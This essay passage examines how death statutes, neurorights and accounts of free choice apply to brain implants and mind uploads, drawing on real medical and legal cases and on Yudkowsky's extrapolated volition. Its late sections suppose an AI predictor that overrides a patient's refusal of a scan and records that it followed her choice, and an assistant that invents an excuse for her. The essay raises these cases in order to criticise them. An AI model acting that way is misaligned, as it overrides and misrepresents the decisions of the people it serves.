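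Kansas passed the first brain-death statute in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme. Other states followed with different wording, and philosophers argued about what should count as death. Robert Veatch wanted to consider people dead once they had permanently lost consciousness, even if they still breathed. Paul Byrne and his colleagues held that only the physical destruction of the whole brain was enough to establish death, since nobody could prove that a loss of function was permanent.

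The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1980 model statute for the states, took a position between these two. It counts a person as dead after the irreversible end of circulation and breathing, or after the "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". A presidential commission that backed the Act deliberately avoided asking what the two tests have in common. Clinton thinks this is why states adopted the Act so quickly. Thirty-seven states now use it, and the others have something similar.

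The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected that a standard of death has to work in every case, and that this one would work only in most. They proposed a statute that defined all death as the death of the brain and treated a stopped heart only as evidence of it. Their position is more coherent, but the commission judged that it broke with tradition unnecessarily, and the statute would have protected few people if few states had adopted it.

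The rule against killing still worked fairly well after death was redefined. Legislators left the prohibition alone and added a second test for death. The new test affects so few patients that most people never notice it. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024) puts deaths diagnosed by brain criteria at under half a per cent of all American deaths. The Harvard committee had also recommended that transplant doctors take no part in declaring death, which removed the most obvious motive for declaring it too early. Tucker's case is a good argument for that recommendation.

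None of this would necessarily help with uploads. There could be many of them, and the company that decides whether an upload counts as alive might also be paying to run it, so it could save money by deciding that the upload isn't alive.

### Dead in California, alive in New Jersey

In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain dead after she bled heavily following throat surgery. Her mother did not accept this. *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021) recounts how the family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people with religious objections opt out of being declared dead by the brain criterion. There she was "statutorily resurrected", and doctors treated her as a living patient in a coma for four and a half years, during which she went through puberty. Her California death certificate dates her death to 2013, and her New Jersey one to 22 June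 2018.

Her status also affected the damages her parents could claim. FindLaw explained that they could claim for her future medical care if a jury found her to be alive, but not if she was dead.

The neurologist Alan Shewmon examined Jahi McMath and reviewed videos of her. According to *Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath*, he concluded that she had stopped meeting the criteria for brain death and was minimally conscious. If he was right, the case mainly shows that a diagnosis of brain death is not always final, which casts more doubt on the tests than on the definition. If he was wrong, the case casts doubt on the definition, because a girl who was legally dead in California grew up.

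Puberty depends on the hypothalamus, a brain region that controls hormones, and the standard tests for brain death do not check whether it works. The Hastings Center reports that about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have some hypothalamic function. The statute requires the end of *all* functions of the entire brain, so read literally, it counts many of these patients as alive. But it also requires doctors to follow accepted medical standards, which classify these patients as dead.

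Other states allow smaller exceptions. New York and California require hospitals to keep supporting the patient for a limited period while the family adjusts, and Illinois has hospitals consider religious beliefs when they record the time of death (Ludka, Hurse and Brummett, 2025, *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*). Only New Jersey requires support to continue until the heart stops.

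The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for the states, set up a committee in 2021 to revise the Act. One draft would have replaced the whole-brain test with permanent coma and permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes. This would have brought the law into line with what doctors test. The NCBC and USCCB (2023), two American Catholic bodies, objected that it would replace whole brain death with "partial brain death". Religious and some secular groups wanted a wider right to opt out, which transplant surgeons and several hospital associations opposed. In autumn 2023 the Commission paused the work indefinitely because it feared that no revision would be widely adopted by the states. Thumma and colleagues, who led the effort, still think the Act needs updating.

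Ludka and colleagues surveyed 1,386 Americans who had first watched a short video about brain death. About 42 per cent agreed that a hospital should have to continue treatment if the family rejects the diagnosis, but only 24 per cent would want continued treatment for themselves. Many respondents would therefore protect a choice they would not make themselves. They came from a paid online panel, but the result suggests that the disagreement is not just due to ignorance of the facts.

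An opt-out seems a reasonable way to handle an unsettled concept when the cases are rare. It moves some of the cost from dissenting families to hospitals and insurers. It also relies on a fallback that both sides accept. Everyone involved agrees that Jahi McMath was dead once her heart had stopped for good. Uploads have no comparable point that would settle the disagreement.

### Otto's notebook

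The sample rule forbids altering a person's body, so what it forbids depends on where the body ends. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind, at least, can extend beyond the skin. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes Clark and Chalmers's example. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has dementia, so he looks up the address in a notebook he uses for everything he wants to remember, and goes too.

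Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what brain cells do for Inga. Their *parity principle* is that a process we would count as mental inside the head should also count as mental outside it. On this view, the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Tesink and colleagues apply this view to a right to mental integrity, reasoning that tearing out the page with the address does to Otto what a drug that erased the memory would do to Inga.

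The main objection, known as "cognitive bloat", is that the same principle would make many other things part of the mind, such as phones, laptops and the pen and paper used for a long multiplication. One repair is to require that the person and the object continuously influence each other. That excludes a camera someone uses once, but it may well admit a smartphone. The protected category would then still be very wide, and stealing someone's phone would count as interfering with their mind.

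The thesis may matter less for protection than it seems to. Otto depends on his notebook, and anyone who knows this and destroys it does him a serious wrong even if his mind ends at his skull. A legislature could make the offence more serious than ordinary theft without deciding whether the thesis is true.

Under existing law, protection depends mostly on where an object is and who owns it. Someone who breaks an artificial leg stored in a cupboard is ordinarily liable for property damage, but pulling it off its owner while she walks would also be an assault. Removing a brain implant requires surgery, so a surgeon who does it without consent commits a battery, whatever the implant is for. Stealing a phone is a property crime, however much of its owner's life is on it, though the contents can be protected separately. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court required police to get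 a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, and remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". But the Court based its decision on privacy and did not treat the phone as part of its owner's body.

These rules work well when the objects inside a person's body are roughly the ones that matter most to her, but they work poorly when she depends on an implant that a company has to maintain.

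### The removal of Rita Leggett's implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, was 49 when she joined a trial of a device from the American company NeuroVista in 2010. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a surgeon laid a silicone strip with sixteen electrodes across the surface of her brain and ran wires under the skin to a unit in her chest. The unit sent her brain signals to a receiver she carried. Once computers had learned the pattern of her seizures, the receiver showed a red light about fifteen minutes before one was due, which gave her time to take a drug that prevented it.

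Before the implant she had about three seizures a month, and during the two-year trial she had none. She could drive and go out alone, and she said of the device, "We became one."

In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money after spending $70 million on the technology and the trial. The battery was designed to last three years, and no company would be left to help if a lead broke or the wound became infected. According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage for it. She was the last person in the trial to have hers removed, and her seizures came back. Six years later she wept when a reporter asked about the device, and said she had lost something that "was a part of me".

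Another patient, Hannah Galvin, hated her implant. It correctly detected up to a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about, and the constant warnings contributed to a depression. She was relieved when surgeons took it out. The device worked remarkably well for only three of the ten people who completed the trial. Gilbert, Cook and O'Brien interviewed six of the trial's patients and found that some had gained a sense of control while others felt estranged from themselves. A rule treating every implant as part of its user's body would therefore misdescribe people like Galvin, but a rule requiring the user's consent to removal would suit both women.

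It is less clear that the removal itself was the wrong done to Leggett. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) argue in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs* that the removal violated her rights whether or not the device had become part of her mind. If it had, she lost a component of herself; otherwise, she lost something her abilities depended on and suffered distress as a result. Ienca has compared removing a device without consent or medical need to taking out someone's organ.

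The comparison fits a working device with years of support ahead of it, but Leggett's had little life left. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review, points out that talk of "forced explantation" can overlook a doctor's duty to avoid unnecessary harm. Even if the device had stayed in her head, she would have lost its warnings. She needed somebody to keep maintaining it, and Cassinadri and Ienca note that trial sponsors have no legal duty to do that unless the trial agreement includes one. Leggett lost her implant even though research guidelines call for continued access to treatments that help. In *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, Okun, Marjenin and colleagues have since worked on an agreed definition of *abandonment*, which seems a better name for this harm than *removal*.

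Leggett's earlier agreement to take part did not settle the matter either. In *Consent in flux* (2026), Zhao and Lin argue that someone who agrees to a device's removal before living with it cannot know what she will be giving up. They would let participants who leave a study keep the implant, with support. The need is growing. In March 2026 China approved an implant that helps paralysed people move their hands. Zhao and Lin describe it as the first invasive brain-computer interface to enter routine clinical use.

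### Rights for brains and rights for brain data

*Neurorights* are rights meant to protect people's brains and minds from technology that can read or change them. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four:

- cognitive liberty, or control over one's own mental activity;
- mental privacy;
- mental integrity, or freedom from unauthorised changes to one's mind;
- psychological continuity.

Chile went furthest in turning such ideas into law. A 2021 amendment to its constitution requires legislation to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain signals. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, had bought a headset and complained about what the company did with his recordings. The court ordered Emotiv to delete them. This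 first major neurorights ruling was about data, since nobody had touched Girardi's brain or changed his thoughts.

American states have also concentrated on data. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own measures in 2025. California's law covers information obtained by measuring a person's nervous system activity, but not information that a company infers from other sources. It therefore doesn't cover a company's guess about someone's mood based on her typing, even if that guess is more accurate than one based on headset readings. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, is broader and includes principles on mental integrity and cognitive liberty, but it is not legally binding.

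Critics think most of this duplicates rights that people already have. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* notes that treaties already protect privacy and health, and that the American Convention on Human Rights and the European Charter of Fundamental Rights protect mental integrity. Zhao and Lin report that the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz makes a similar argument based on the rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought. Duplicate rights can do harm, because courts have to work out how the old and new versions differ, and a company can argue that a narrow new right shows that the older, wider one never covered brain data.

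The critics seem right about recordings and unconsented surgery, where ordinary rights to privacy and bodily integrity already cover most cases. Their position is weaker on mental integrity, because the older treaties that name it do not define it and courts have not clearly settled its scope. Both sides offer little to people who depend on a device. Cassinadri and Ienca read cognitive liberty as including a claim to technical support, but rights against interference do not usually oblige anyone to replace a battery. The case report on Leggett appealed to the European Charter, which does not apply in Australia. A trial agreement that set aside money for maintenance would probably have helped her more than either cognitive liberty or the Charter.

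### Ana's implant and the upload's server

Unlike Leggett's implant, Ana's stimulates her brain as well as monitoring it. Existing protections apply quite unevenly to her implant and to the computer that runs her upload.

| Protection | Ana's implant | The server that runs her upload |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily integrity | Forbids surgery without her consent, but may not forbid switching the implant off by radio | Does not apply, since there is no living tissue |
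| Neural-data laws | Cover recordings of her brain activity | Probably do not cover the upload's activity, which comes from no nervous system |
| Mental integrity | Covers changes to the pulses that alter her mental states | Covers the server if the upload has a mind and the law lets her hold rights |
| Property law | Protects whoever owns the device | Protects the clinic |

A software update that changed when the implant sends its pulses would alter Ana's moods without anyone touching her. Tesink and colleagues think any account of mental interference should include deliberately altering someone's mental states by altering the physical basis of those states. The update would therefore count as interference even for people who believe the mind is confined to the brain. Whether the pulses also replace her choices is a separate question.

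The same definition covers the server that runs an uploaded person, without any appeal to extended minds. Otto's notebook is at most a small part of what he thinks with, whereas the server is all the upload has to think with. Deciding which equipment counts is harder. Her program may share a machine with a payroll system and move to a different one overnight, so protecting the first machine as we protect a body would cover the payroll system too and stop covering her once she moved. The power supply is more like a ventilator, which we don't usually call part of the patient even though cutting it off can kill her. It would make more sense to protect the upload's stored state and her continued running than any piece of hardware.

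The wording of the death statutes also matters at Ana's second stage, when artificial parts have replaced all her neurons. If "brain" in the Uniform Determination of Death Act means the living organ, all its functions have ended. Meeting one of the Act's tests is enough, so she would be legally dead even though she is awake and eating. A court would surely reject this absurd reading, since she would pass every bedside test for being alive. The draft that the Commission shelved avoids the problem because it depends on whether the patient is in a coma and can breathe, and she plainly isn't in a coma.

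An upload's protection depends heavily on one word that the committee argued about. The Act says "irreversible", and the draft said "permanent". In this debate, a loss is irreversible if nobody could undo it, and permanent if it will not undo itself and nobody is going to try. In hospitals, "permanent" lets doctors declare death sooner, which worries people who want more protection for patients, but it would make an upload safer. An owner who paused an upload and stored her file could say for centuries that nothing irreversible had happened. Under "permanent", he would have ended her life once it was settled that nobody would restart her.

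The clinic could also go bankrupt, as NeuroVista did. Its creditors would want the servers, and a law that treated them only as property would let the creditors wipe and sell them. Unlike Leggett's implant, which no other company could take over without knowing how to maintain it, the upload can be copied to another computer before the sale. A rule that gave her time to move would therefore cost the creditors very little, provided somebody was willing to pay for the new machine.

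## Whose choice it is when an implant, an assistant or a prediction takes part

With good enough instruments, an engineer could describe one of Ana's mornings with the implant as electrical activity, from the pulse to her feet touching the floor, without using the word "choice". But he could describe a morning without an implant the same way, so the physical description alone can't show that the pulse replaced her choice. The sample rule forbids replacing a person's choice, so anyone applying it needs a way to tell which of the physical processes behind an action make it that person's own.

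### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looked for the answer in how a person's desires relate to one another. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as stay in bed. People also have desires about their desires, and someone has a *second-order volition* when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but does not want to act on the craving. His desire to feel it is therefore not a second-order volition.

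Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same irresistible craving:

- The unwilling addict hates the craving and struggles against it. When he takes the drug, he acts against his will, although the desire is literally his own.
- The "wanton" addict does not care which of his desires wins. He may reason well about how to get the drug, but he has no second-order volitions.
- The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would renew it if it faded. He could not have resisted, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely, because he wants this desire to move him.

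Suppose Ana, when depressed, lies in bed wishing that her desire to go to work would win. She is then like the unwilling addict, and a pulse that makes that desire win gives her the will she wants. If another patient wholeheartedly wants to rest, an identical pulse makes him act against his will. On Frankfurt's account, then, examining the pulse alone cannot show whether it replaced a choice.

Frankfurt also holds that a person must have second-order volitions, which excludes very young children. Adopting his whole theory to clarify "choice" in the sample rule would therefore also narrow "person".

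It isn't obvious why Ana's desire about a desire should be more truly hers than her desire to stay in bed, since both are desires. Frankfurt replies that once someone commits herself decisively to a desire, no further question about higher-order desires remains. Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) appeals to values instead. People can want something without thinking it good, and in Watson's view an action is unfree when someone's own motives stop her from getting what she values most. This explains why a craving can seem alien to the person who has it, but it helps less with depression, which can also change what people think is worth doing.

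### Desires that someone else installed

Suppose a technician reprograms the implant overnight. Ana wakes up wanting to give the clinic her savings, wants that desire to move her, and judges the gift to be a good one. She meets Frankfurt's condition and Watson's, yet the choice seems to be the technician's. Philosophers call an objection based on this kind of case a manipulation objection.

Frankfurt considered a similar case in a footnote, in which someone deliberately turns the willing addict into an addict. He suggested that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may both be fully responsible for turning on a light. This view lets us blame the technician, but it also implies that the gift is really Ana's, which is hard to accept if she would have refused to make it the day before.

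Other philosophers add a condition on how the desire arose. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) uses Alfred Mele's names for the two approaches. *Internalist* accounts require only that the person endorses the desire on reflection, while *externalist* accounts also require the right causal history. John Christman asks, roughly, whether she would have resisted the process that produced the desire if she had paid attention to it. Mele asks whether the process bypassed her ability to assess and control her own attitudes. The desire produced by the overnight reprogramming fails both tests.

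But nobody chooses her own upbringing either, and Derk Pereboom has built an argument on this. It starts with a man whose reasoning neuroscientists directly control and moves by stages through strict childhood training to ordinary *determinism*, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Pereboom argues that the differences between these cases don't affect responsibility, so if the controlled man is not responsible, nobody in a determined world is. A defender of the history condition can answer that bypassing does make a difference. A child whose parents trained her strictly may grow up able to question the training, but Ana had no opportunity to question the new program before it changed what she valued.

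The history condition has an awkward result for uploads. If the upload is Ana, her love for her daughter developed over many years. But if the upload is someone new, the clinic installed all her values this morning without giving her a chance to assess them, so none of her choices would be her own. A defender could apply the condition only to people who already had values that the process overrode. What the technician did to Ana would then still violate the condition, but a new upload could make choices of her own.

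Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, separates operational, strategic and moral autonomy, so a person can have some without the others. A good person brainwashed into doing harm still acts intentionally and works out how to reach her goal, so she keeps operational and strategic autonomy even if we would not hold her morally responsible. This seems right as a description. For the sample rule, it means that evidence of careful planning does not rule out that someone has replaced the planner's choice.

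### Whether a predictable brain makes choices

*Compatibilists* hold that people can make free choices and be responsible for them even if determinism is true. This view offers a reply to the possible objection that the technician makes no difference because brains obey physical laws and a good enough predictor could announce everyone's decisions in advance.

Isaiah Berlin asked what reason anyone could have, in a determined world, for blaming ordinary people but not kleptomaniacs. Watson answers that the usual distinction between free and unfree actions depends on whether someone's own motives prevent her from doing what she values, and that this difference would remain even if every action had a cause. Frankfurt likewise sees no contradiction in saying that prior causes determine whether a person has the will she wants.

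Strawson makes a related point about psychoanalysis in *Freedom and Resentment*. We say that successful treatment restores a patient's freedom, because her conscious purposes now explain what she does. If having causes were enough to make behaviour unfree, we could not say this, since her behaviour after treatment has causes too.

These arguments about determinism extend fairly naturally to prediction. A friend who knows that Ana will refuse to lend her car has not refused on her behalf. The forecast comes true because Ana cares about the car and distrusts the borrower, so her reasons still produce the refusal.

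An opponent can insist that a real choice requires an alternative open to the person choosing at that moment. Watson allows that compatibilism might fail for deeper reasons, so the question is still open. But if determinism abolished choice, it would do so for everyone, and the sample rule's clause on choice would protect nobody. Arbital's advice on rescuing values is meant to prevent that kind of conclusion. The compatibilist reading at least preserves the difference between Ana's refusal and the technician's gift.

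### What the timing experiments measured

Some neuroscientists have argued from experiments that people decide to act before they are aware of deciding. In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to make a small hand movement whenever they felt like it, while they watched a dot travel round a clock face. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movement. On average, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before the movement.

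In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and others asked volunteers in a brain scanner to press a left or right button whenever they liked. A program trained on the scans could predict their choices with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, from brain activity several seconds before the reported decision. Such a forecast supplies about 0.03 of the one bit of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely buttons, and a slight early leaning toward one button would be enough to produce that accuracy.

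Libet's result depends on reading the start of the readiness potential as the moment of an unconscious decision. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different reading in 2012. In their model, activity *x* changes according to

dx = (I − kx) dt + c dW,

where I is a steady push, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and c dW is random noise. Without noise, *x* would settle at I/k. The threshold for movement is somewhat higher than that, so the hand moves only when noise happens to carry the activity over it.

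Researchers measure a readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. This selects only stretches that ended in a threshold crossing, so the average slopes upward even if nothing was decided when the slope began. Averaging river levels over the weeks before each flood would show the same kind of rise, though nothing at the start of those weeks had fixed the date of the flood. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* (2017) reports that the model fits recordings from spontaneous movement tasks well. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), Schurger argued that the noise at each moment resembles the noise just before it, and confirmed two new predictions that follow from this.

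*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (2018) also supports this view, describing findings that people are more likely to start a movement, and react faster to outside signals, when the motor areas of the brain are more excitable. *Probing for intentions* (2025) still calls the readiness potential's role in starting an action contested, although it concludes that the early part does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019), Schurger's model leaves room for a conscious decision to move now but does not explain what that decision would contribute if brain activity crosses the threshold at a random moment.

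*The performance of mind* (2026) points out that Libet's volunteers had already agreed to move at some point, a conscious decision that the clock did not time. Only their awareness of exactly when they would move came late. The experiments are good evidence that people don't consciously start every small movement, but poor evidence about decisions such as whether to have brain surgery, which people make by weighing reasons over weeks. Even if an unconscious process began each action, Frankfurt and Watson could still call the action the person's own, because neither requires awareness to come first.

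Schurger's reading matters for implants. Suppose a device detects the early rise and moves Ana's hand at once, to save her half a second. If random activity often rises and then falls back without reaching the threshold, the device will sometimes move her hand when she would not have moved it herself.

### One patient under two settings

In deep brain stimulation, electrodes send pulses into a chosen part of the brain. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had received the electrodes three years earlier. The stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, believed he was enormously important and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but he could not leave his bed. No setting in between gave him both movement and a sound mind.

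The patient could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward, able to move but manic. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, because they considered him competent then. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

His competence changed with the setting, which gave the doctors a reason to rely on one answer over the other. That reason seems sound, but it does not settle whether his later actions in the manic state were his own choice. If he spent money then and was glad that the urge to spend moved him, he resembled Frankfurt's willing addict. While competent, he had chosen the stimulation that caused the urge, so an externalist might also accept the urge's history. Watson could still ask whether a manic man's enthusiasms express what he values.

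Richter reports that the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer interpreted the decision as a matter of authenticity and another philosopher, Walter Glannon, as one of autonomy, and warns that such readings are somewhat speculative. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) argue that stimulation can change someone's values, habits and understanding of herself without making her numerically a different person, much as divorce or widowhood can. They think the important question is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. This is sensible when her answer is steady, but her answer might depend on the stimulation setting.

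*The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* (2015) presents a hypothetical case in which a woman with anorexia agrees to stimulation. She welcomes her changed desires and asks for more while it is on, but is horrified by the changes and withdraws her agreement when it is off. Because she endorses her desires in both states, Frankfurt's test supports both choices. If she can also understand her situation in both states, competence can't determine which choice should count.

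Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, propose looking at a person's values over time. A wish that fits values she has long held has a better claim to be hers than one that appears when the stimulator is switched on. But an illness can last for years, and if duration were all that mattered, the values she held during ten years of anorexia would outweigh those she held during a month of recovery. Their account also draws on a theory about how well a person's attitudes fit together, which might favour the values she held in recovery if the rest of her life, such as her friendships and work, made more sense with them.

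Ana's doctors could not find out what she really wants just by switching off her implant. Without the pulses she is depressed, and the depression affects her answer as much as the pulses do. They could ask what she valued before she became ill, but if she became ill at fourteen, that would let a child decide for a woman of forty.

### When a device completes the action

People rarely choose the details of what they do. Someone who reaches for a cup decides to drink, but her nervous system sets the angle of each finger. When a paralysed woman steers a robotic arm through an implant, the software that closes the fingers around the cup does what her nerves once did, so it would be odd to say that it had replaced a choice. Richter argues on similar grounds that people can delegate operational and strategic tasks to a device without losing their moral autonomy.

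But a detail can be part of what someone is choosing. If Ana asks an AI assistant to tell her sister that she can't come to dinner, and the assistant makes up an excuse, it has made a choice for her that she might care about more than the dinner.

Asking users whether they feel in control may not settle such cases, because users of *brain-computer interfaces*, which turn brain signals into commands, differ a great deal in what they report. Psychologists call the feeling of being in control the *sense of agency*. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* (2025) divides it into an immediate feeling of control and a considered judgement about who caused an action. Zhao and Lin describe an interview study of nine users, one of whom said that the robotic arm "became my arm" on the second day of training. These users tended to blame themselves when the interface made a mistake. By contrast,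 all seven people who tried a headset in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025) reported only partial or low control, and some gave part of the credit to the computer. Practice or equipment quality may explain the difference, and both groups were very small.

*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) reports an experiment with one paralysed person whose interface restored hand movement. The experiment varied how well the movements matched the person's intentions. The timing of a slow rhythm in the motor cortex, before the hand moved, predicted whether the participant would claim the movement. A judgement of agency may therefore depend partly on the state of the brain before the movement, as well as on who controlled the hand.

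Indirect measures also have problems. In *intentional binding*, researchers use people's estimates of the time between an action and its result as a sign of how responsible they feel. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) notes doubts about whether such measures predict how users fare. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that the measure tracked the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer, as someone using an assistant does.

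*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) adds that people can feel in control when they are not, and can be in control without feeling it. Working with an AI system may reduce the feeling even if the person's control stays the same. A user's sense of agency matters for her wellbeing, but it can't show whether a choice was hers.

A calculation shows how a choice could disappear unnoticed. Suppose Ana has lost her speech and answers yes-or-no questions through an interface. Her brain signal indicates the right answer 75 per cent of the time. To reduce errors, the designers add a language model that has learned that people in her situation answer yes to such questions 90 per cent of the time. Ana also answers yes 90 per cent of the time.

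| Her brain signal indicates | Odds from the signal | Odds from the language model | Combined odds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 to 1 for yes | 9 to 1 for yes | 27 to 1 for yes | Yes |
| No | 3 to 1 for no | 9 to 1 for yes | 3 to 1 for yes | Yes |

The interface now always outputs yes, so Ana can no longer refuse anything. Because she usually means yes, she might take a while to notice. An engineer who measured only accuracy would report an improvement, since the interface is now right 90 per cent of the time, up from 75 per cent. Ana could refuse again only if her signal became more than 90 per cent accurate, or if the designers accepted more errors overall.

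### Acting on what Ana would have chosen

That interface guesses what Ana means. A far better predictor could guess what she would choose if she knew more, and act on that even when she says something else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduced the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Taking box A is Fred's *decision*. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box B his *volition*, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper could tell Fred, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The helper could also let him make the mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time.

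*Extrapolated volition* is what someone would want if she knew the facts she is missing, had longer to think and were more the person she wishes to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

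Yudkowsky describes three ways in which extrapolation can become unreliable:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Her actual decision is "ground zero".
- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is.
- **Muddle** is how far her wishes contradict one another, as when she would complain whether or not she got a banana.

The proposal was for a very powerful AI to extrapolate the wishes of humankind as a whole, including how people would influence one another as they matured, and to act where the results agreed. Yudkowsky begins with the danger of obeying requests literally. If Fred orders a genie to stop warning him and grant a fatal wish, giving him that genie seems little better than shooting him. A fixed list of moral principles would be dangerous too, because it would leave out most of what people care about and preserve the mistakes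 of whoever wrote it. People once regarded slavery as normal, and some present customs may look as bad to our descendants. Extrapolation is meant to correct such mistakes by standards that people already hold or would come to hold.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* questions whether people's extrapolated wishes would still represent them. A hunter-gatherer wants to hunt well and become chief, while a modern computer scientist may want to solve an abstract puzzle about a simulated board. If enough learning would turn the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, it's not clear why the scientist's wishes should govern the hunter-gatherer's life. Yudkowsky himself doubts that today's Fred would recognise some of his possible later selves. On Parfit's view of survival, a version of Ana that differed enough from her would continue her only slightly, so the predictor would be following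 the wishes of someone closer to a stranger.

Suppose Ana tells the clinic she does not want another scan. A predictor calculates that she would agree if she understood the technology and had thought about it for a year, so it orders the scan and records that it followed her choice. A mind redefining "choice" could arrive at this reading in good faith. In most familiar cases, people pick what they would also pick with a little more information, so "what she picks" and "what she would pick" both fit nearly all the examples. The predicted choice is also steadier, because it doesn't change when she is tired or misled.

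Under this reading, Ana's choice would be whatever a correct calculation about her produced, so she could sleep through every decision in her life without anyone breaking the rule. The rule would no longer protect anything she does, even though it would still contain the word "choice".

Frankfurt's account gives a reason to object even when the calculation is right and a person gets what she would have wanted. On his account, how fully a desire is her own depends partly on whether she sides with it, and a prediction that she would side with it does not mean that she has. Some decisions also have no answer to predict until someone makes them. Yudkowsky accepts this, and wants the AI to leave options open wherever its predictions of what people would want vary widely.

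Predicted wishes sometimes justify interference. If Ana reaches for a glass that she doesn't know contains poison, almost anyone would knock it out of her hand. Afterwards, they can tell her about the poison and let her decide what to do next. When there is time to explain first, the predictor can give Ana the facts and let her choose. Overriding her is needed only if there is no time, or if she has heard the explanation and still says no.

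Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should accept a refusal of that kind. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", a friend should stop. His reasons are that people extrapolate one another badly and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a powerful AI, which might have neither fault. But better prediction does not remove Ana's interest in deciding for herself, and Yudkowsky plainly takes that interest seriously. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that his most painful memories are of people who "thought they knew better than me" and acted on his behalf.

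The 2004 proposal also contains limits that the clinic's predictor lacks. Yudkowsky wants extrapolated wishes to count more readily as a reason to stop something than as a reason to do it, and he wants the reasons to act to weaken faster as distance grows. He suggests that the AI set a few background rules instead of managing individual lives, and that direct voting replace extrapolation once people are wise enough. But he regards most of these limits as guesses that humanity's extrapolated wishes could revise, and he declines to include a bill of rights. His list of things that might shock people today includes a future in which everyone becomes an upload "whether they like it or not". A "Last Judge" with an off switch might check the outcome first, but that would give one person a veto and would not return Ana's decision to her.

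Yudkowsky also warns that people should work out their own philosophies, or they may end up unable to answer a question except by asking their volitions. The same could happen to Ana. The predictor learns what she would choose from how she has chosen so far. If it takes over when she is thirty, by the time she is seventy it will be extrapolating from a woman who has had no practice at choosing for forty years.

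Accurate prediction may also require a very detailed model of Ana. Yudkowsky considers the worry that such a model could become a person, and replies that keeping it from being sentient might limit its accuracy or bias its answers, including its answer about which models are sentient. Without that restriction, the model might be a person who actually makes the informed choice about the scan. She would be an unregistered upload of Ana, and the predictor would have no further use for her once she had answered.

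## Ways of writing a protection that survives redefinition

The sample rule doesn't clearly forbid the clinic from deleting a predictive model of Ana that was detailed enough to be a person. Drafters could have written the rule in several other ways, each of which would settle some of Ana's cases. They may need to combine these, since wording that works well under a new ontology can work badly when a person is copied.

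### Fixing the meaning at a date

A drafter can specify that "person" means what English speakers meant by it on 1 January 2026. Even a mind with very strange concepts could apply this definition, because historical records show how people used the word in 2026. Similarly, a historian can work out which patients a medieval doctor would have called lepers without sharing the doctor's theory of disease.

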